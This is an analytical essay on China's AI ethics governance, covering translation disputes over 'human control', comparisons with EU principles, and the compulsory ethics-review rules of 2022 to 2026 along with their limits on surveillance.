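The fourth basic norm ends differently in the two main English translations. CSET's has AI "always under human control", while *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the version in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has "always under meaningful human control". The Chinese, 始终处于人类控制之下, matches CSET's wording and has no word for "meaningful".

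AGORA took its text from a research centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng directs that centre and helped produce the Chinese and English versions of the 2019 principles, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development*. The extra word might therefore reflect how a committee member understood the clause, but a translator might equally have used a familiar English phrase.

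That phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was central to talks at the United Nations (Liu and Xu, *Human-controllable AI*, 2025). The worry was that a person could be nominally in charge of a machine that acts too fast to supervise. Many writers therefore came to think that "mere" human control was not enough (Kozlovski, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, 2025).

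The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a more exact form in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

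If a loan officer approves 400 of an AI system's recommendations a day and can switch the system off, it is under human control in the everyday sense. It would still fail the tracking condition if it refused reliable borrowers because of the phones they owned, and the tracing condition if nobody at the bank or the software company understood it well enough to answer for it.

The conditions are harder to meet for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent can follow all its immediate instructions and still defeat their purpose, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) calls a failure of "distal tracking".

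The AGORA wording thus suggests that the committee adopted a demanding test, but the Chinese text sets a simpler one. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the same norm requires that people have full power to make their own decisions, and an officer who approves everything on the screen arguably does not exercise that power. "Meaningful human control" also has no agreed definition, so adding the phrase would not have given companies a clear standard.

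The difference matters more in diplomacy, where governments argue over these words. *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* (2023), a Tsinghua report by Zhu Rongsheng, Qiao Guangyu and Su Shi on the politics of human control over lethal autonomous weapons, describes rival groups of states that disagree about how people should control the use of force and how much control is necessary. In its 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, China repeated the committee's phrase about humans as the finally responsible party and called for human control of weapons, again without "meaningful". A diplomat who relied on AGORA's text could wrongly conclude that the committee had endorsed the stronger term.

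The translators also disagreed about the right to stop a system, which CSET translates as "terminate" and AGORA as "suspend". AGORA is right this time, because the Chinese word is 中止 (suspend), not its homophone 终止 (terminate). A bank could suspend its scoring system for an afternoon while engineers fixed a fault.

### The comparison with Europe

Translation is only part of the difficulty. People can also agree on a word and mean different things by it, as Pascale Fung and Hubert Etienne argued in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021). The paper compares the committee's eight principles of 2019 with seven requirements from the European Union's expert group on AI, and explains the differences through political history, opinion surveys and popular culture. It was written before the Ethical Norms appeared.

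Fung and Etienne's best example is privacy, which both lists include. They argued that Europeans want protection from both companies and the state, whereas the Chinese principles are aimed at companies and criminals and leave the state with full access to personal data. On fairness, the European group was concerned with discrimination by gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese committee was concerned with gaps between regions and with data monopolies. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) similarly says that China limits transparency to protect national interests and companies' technology. Western companies also keep trade secrets, so only the limit for national interests suggests much of a difference.

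Fung and Etienne also thought the Chinese principles were softer than the European ones. They argued that Europeans wrote that AI "must be fair", while the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence wanted to remove bias only "as much as possible". That phrase appears in the English version they used of the committee's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), but the Chinese version simply calls for eliminating bias. Their other example is accurate, since the committee did ask developers to "continuously improve" transparency. But the European guidelines were voluntary too, so the word "must" did not oblige companies to do anything.

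They traced these differences to Confucian trust in virtuous rulers and an Enlightenment concern for individual rights. This explanation is difficult to test with two short documents. Japan fits it poorly, as they partly recognised, because the country shares much of the Confucian heritage but its people have little trust in their government.

There is also a good case that the texts converge. Chinese and European engineers learn the same methods, publish at the same conferences and help write the same international standards. Fung and Etienne made part of this case themselves, concluding that the two sets of principles were complementary and that countries should adopt them together.

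The Ethical Norms strengthen this case. The committee moved closer to the European requirement of "human agency and oversight" by including the rights to refuse, leave and halt an AI system. In Article 7, it also asked officials to respect privacy. Developers in Shanghai and Berlin could now follow much the same advice when designing a loan-scoring system, though they would still differ over what to do if the police asked for the applicants' data.

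## Did any of this bind companies or the state?

The governance committee put the Ethical Norms into effect on the day it published them, but CSET notes that the text contains no method of enforcement and mentions no punishments. Articles 23 to 25 make the committee responsible for interpreting the norms and guiding their use. Government departments at every level, companies, universities and associations may, but need not, write more specific rules based on them. The committee also promised to revise the norms as the economy and the technology develop.

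AGORA's listing of the norms as "proposed" and not yet enacted is misleading, because Article 25 left nothing to enact. AGORA also classes them as applying mainly to the private sector rather than the government, although five of the articles are for officials. The text of the norms covers a police force as much as a software company, but the committee was a group of experts with no power to discipline either.

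### Three approaches to governing AI

In January 2022 Sheehan described three approaches: CAC wrote binding rules for online algorithms, CAICT developed tests and certificates, and MOST published ethical guidance and relied on companies and researchers to supervise themselves.

Sheehan put CAC clearly ahead because its approach was the most mature and suited the government's increasingly hands-on treatment of technology companies, and because CAC had the most bureaucratic weight. CAICT's testing was at an early stage, and MIIT's leaders had not yet issued their own policy on trustworthy AI. Sheehan called MOST's approach the lightest and compared it to the OECD and UNESCO principles. He thought it was so out of step with the rest of Chinese technology policy that it might have little effect.

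Sheehan also expected CAC to need the others. A regulator that orders companies to explain their algorithms has to decide what counts as an explanation, and CAICT was the body most likely to work that out. He thought MIIT might gain power as regulation spread from the internet to cars and medicine. MIIT did come to lead AI ethics review in 2026, though it took that role more from MOST than from CAC.

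### CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms

CAC published its draft on 27 August 2021, a month before the Ethical Norms. It covered the software that determines what people see in news, video and shopping apps. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) has 30 articles. Companies would have to let users switch off personalised recommendations. Companies able to influence public opinion would also have to file details of their algorithms with CAC within ten working days of launching a service. CAC could issue warnings, order changes, suspend updates to a service and impose fines of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan.

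Soon afterwards, CAC and other regulators issued a three-year plan for governing all internet algorithms. It mentioned trustworthy algorithms and company ethics committees, and Sheehan suspected that other ministries had asked for these additions.

The final rules took effect on 1 March 2022. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) shows several changes from the draft:

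- Companies must have a system for ethics review, which the draft did not mention.
- The maximum fine rose to 100,000 yuan, about $15,000.
- MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator joined CAC in enforcing the rules.
- CAC removed a ban on labelling users with "discriminatory or biased" tags.
- Companies must still explain decisions that greatly affect users, but users lost an explicit right to demand an explanation and a remedy.

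The new duty of ethics review carried a fine, whereas MOST had only recommended such review. A large platform could easily afford the $15,000, but a suspension of updates could be very costly for a news or video app.

Binding rules were not always better for users than voluntary ones. The governance committee had asked developers to avoid bias, while CAC dropped its ban on discriminatory tags. CAC used its power over companies for censorship as well as consumer protection. It ordered them to promote "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", phrases that in China usually mean content the Party approves of.

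### Ethics review becomes compulsory, 2021 to 2023

MOST took a slower route, releasing draft guidelines for all the sciences in July 2021. CSET translated part of them as *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021). MOST wanted universities, laboratories and companies to set up committees to review research that might endanger life, privacy, the environment or social stability.

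The general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the final version in March 2022. They shortened the title from "Guiding Opinions" to "Opinions", which CSET considers less authoritative. The change of issuer probably mattered more than the change of title, since the two offices, unlike MOST, could give instructions to every ministry.

The Party and State Council's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022, translated by CSET) made ethics committees compulsory for organisations doing sensitive research in AI, medicine and the life sciences. It also told officials to turn important ethical norms into law. For violations, officials could stop a project, recover its funding, withdraw honours and professional certificates, or temporarily ban a researcher from government-funded work. Most of these penalties would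 hurt a university laboratory more than a company with private investors.

MOST and nine other bodies, including the science committee of the Central Military Commission, then wrote the procedures. Their rules took effect in December 2023 and appear in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023). A committee needs at least seven members, including people with backgrounds in ethics and law and some from outside the organisation. Two-thirds of the members present must support a decision. The organisation must register its committee on a national platform within 30 days and report on its work every year.

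The 2023 measures also define violations, such as forging documents, skipping a review or exceeding what a committee approved. However, they refer officials to other laws for the penalties.

### The trial measures of April 2026

MIIT and ten other bodies published draft measures specifically for AI in August 2025, and MIIT and nine others issued the final trial measures in April 2026. Organisations have duties under the measures and can face penalties, so the state news agency's English term for them, "trial guideline", is too weak (Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026)). Zhu (2026), in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, more accurately described them as the country's first dedicated regulations on the subject.

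The final text is stricter than the draft in most respects, based on a comparison of CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025) with the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026).

| Subject | Draft, August 2025 | Final measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a committee | Organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" | Organisations that need one under the 2023 measures |
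| Risks an applicant must assess | Those from intended use, misuse and abuse | Those from expected use |
| Privacy | Not a separate subject of review | A separate subject of review |
| Laws named for penalties | Law on scientific and technological progress | The same law, and those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

The change on misuse, by contrast, loosened the requirement. A developer of voice-cloning software would have had to consider fraud under the draft, but could now argue that fraud is not an expected use.

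#### Who needs a committee?

Article 9 refers back to the 2023 measures, which require an AI organisation to have a committee only if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. Neither text defines "sensitive", so a company has some room to decide that the duty does not apply. Geopolitechs overstates the duty in its commentary, which says that every university, research institution and company developing AI must set up a committee.

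The duty to obtain a review is broader and covers AI research and development that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. An organisation without a suitable committee must send such a project to an outside service centre.

#### What does it check?

The project leader submits a plan, a risk assessment and details of the data and algorithms. At least five committee members meet to consider six subjects:

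- Human well-being: whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- Fairness: whether the choice of training data is reasonable, and whether the developers have taken steps against bias and "algorithmic exploitation", a term that Geopolitechs links to the treatment of delivery workers and drivers.
- Control: whether the system can cope with extreme conditions and users can intervene.
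- Transparency: whether the developers disclose its purpose, logic and risks.
- Accountability: whether they keep logs that would allow someone to trace a fault.
- Privacy: whether they protect personal data at every stage.

The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, send it back for changes or reject it. An applicant who disagrees can appeal within three working days, but only to the same committee. After approval, the committee checks the project at least once a year and can suspend or end it. Two members can handle a low-risk project under a simplified procedure.

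The measures are much more specific than the Ethical Norms, but they leave the hardest judgements to the committee. Reviewers of the loan-scoring system would have to ask about bias against villagers, but the measures do not define an acceptable gap in approval rates. Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on ethics for the industrial and information technology sector, told Zhu that developers must turn ethical principles into quantifiable indicators. Tao Dacheng had said much the same in 2021.

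Geopolitechs compares the system to the regulation of medicines. The comparison is too strong for most projects, because the developer's own committee decides whether to approve them, which a drug company cannot do for its own medicine.

#### Which projects need a second review?

Outside experts must check the committee's decision on three kinds of project:

- Systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health.
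- Models and apps able to influence public opinion or mobilise people.
- Highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks.

A provincial authority or national ministry organises the experts, who have 30 days to respond. The original committee must base its final decision on their opinion and then check the project at least every six months. Software that controls a driverless bus would need this expert review, but a loan-scoring system probably would not.

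Article 26 exempts developers from the second review if their system already needs registration or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, and that process covers ethics. MIIT's science and technology department said in April 2026 that this would reduce the burden on companies. Chatbots and news apps are obvious examples of systems that can influence public opinion, but the exemption could let many of them avoid the outside experts and deal only with existing regulators such as CAC.

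#### What sanctions exist?

The measures contain no fines of their own, as SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) points out. Officials must instead use the four laws named in Article 32. If a company mishandles personal data, they can use the law on personal information. If a company skips its ethics review but breaks no rule on data or security, the outcome is less certain and would depend largely on how officials apply the law on scientific and technological progress.

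#### The pilot of May 2026

A month later, MIIT announced a pilot in the provincial-level regions that have national zones for AI innovation. Local officials are to refine the rules, help organisations form committees, explore setting up service centres and turn their experience into technical standards (Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026)). These tasks suggest that much of the system was not yet in place when the measures took effect.

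CAICT wants to run one of the service centres. It planned to speed up its preparations in the second half of 2026, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026). The centre would advise companies and review their projects. MIIT and its partners barred service centres from carrying out both the initial and second reviews of the same project, but not from reviewing a project they had advised on. CAICT could therefore review a risk plan it had helped to write.

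### Did the rules of 2026 come from the Ethical Norms?

The norms did not legally bind companies or the state. Article 1 of the 2026 measures does not name them as a basis. It lists the law on scientific and technological progress, the 2022 Opinions, the 2023 measures and "other relevant" laws and provisions. MIIT's account of the background to the 2026 measures also starts with the 2022 Opinions and leaves out the norms.

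However, some of the wording in the 2026 measures matches the norms. Article 3 of the measures has seven principles. Five, including fairness and transparency, come from the 2022 Opinions. The other two, on privacy (保护隐私安全) and on controllable and trustworthy AI (确保可控可信), are specific to this field and match two of the six headings in MOST's announcement of the norms character for character. Article 1 of both the measures and the norms also lists fairness, justice, harmony and safety in the same order.

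The overlap makes it likely that the drafters knew the norms and borrowed from them, though these are short, common phrases that officials may have taken from somewhere else. The duty to hold reviews comes instead from the guidelines that MOST released two months before the norms. China would probably have made ethics review compulsory even without the governance committee's code.

### Company ethics committees

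There is little public evidence that these committees have changed products. Sheehan writes that after September 2021, MOST encouraged leading technology companies to form them and audit their own products. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, written earlier that year, found that few companies had gone beyond general principles.

One exception was Megvii, a face-recognition company. Its ethics committee was supposed to make recommendations to the board, based on internal investigations and whistleblower reports. But one of the foreign members Megvii listed said he had never joined, and MERICS could not tell whether the committee had changed anything.

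Companies changed more visibly when users complained or regulators intervened. In 2019 the face-swapping app ZAO caused an outcry over privacy and copyright, and regulators quickly ordered its owner to make corrections. The same year, a man sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for introducing face recognition at its entrance, and won.

Since December 2023, organisations have had to send the government annual reports on their committees' work, but the 2023 measures do not require anyone to publish these reports. Publishing even a yearly count of rejected or suspended projects would help outsiders judge whether the committees ever turn projects down.

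### The surveillance objection

China uses AI for mass surveillance, so critics could reasonably question the value of these efforts. Sheehan acknowledged the temptation to dismiss the new policies as a "fig leaf" for human rights abuses, but warned that doing so would mean missing important changes in regulation.

MERICS made a more careful criticism, accepting that many Chinese officials and researchers were sincere about ethics but arguing that this sincerity coexisted with the surveillance of Uighurs and other minorities. The Party puts political security ahead of individual rights, so its leaders see no contradiction in protecting most consumers from harmful AI while using AI against people they regard as a threat. China's data protection rules reflected the same priorities, restricting companies far more than the police.

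MERICS also said companies were unlikely to resist because the government supports AI companies through its policies and is often a major customer. A company that refused police work could lose income and political favour. Megvii is again the best example. One of its executives sat on the governance committee, and it had its own ethics principles and committee. MERICS also named it among several companies associated with software for tracking minorities.

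Defenders of the ethics texts can reply that soft guidance prepared the way for binding rules, and there is good evidence for this in the case of companies. In 2021 MERICS found that hospital ethics committees did not cover most medical AI, because technology companies had developed it. Two years later, MOST and its partners made companies responsible for reviewing their own research. This argument is weaker for CAC's rules on algorithms, since CAC published its draft before the Ethical Norms and had its own reasons for acting.

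Ethics review does not work as a check on surveillance. In Article 7, the committee had asked officials to respect privacy and freedom, but none of the later rules on ethics review gives a citizen or an outside body a way to hold the police to that. The 2023 and 2026 measures deal with research and development, and they do not clearly cover a police force that buys a finished system. The 2023 measures say only that people should handle national security matters "properly and in accordance with laws and regulations".

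A company developing software to identify Uighurs should in principle need a review, because the project poses an obvious risk to human dignity. A committee appointed by the company, or a service centre it had hired, would make the first decision. If the project also needed a second review, the government, which might be the customer, would choose the experts.
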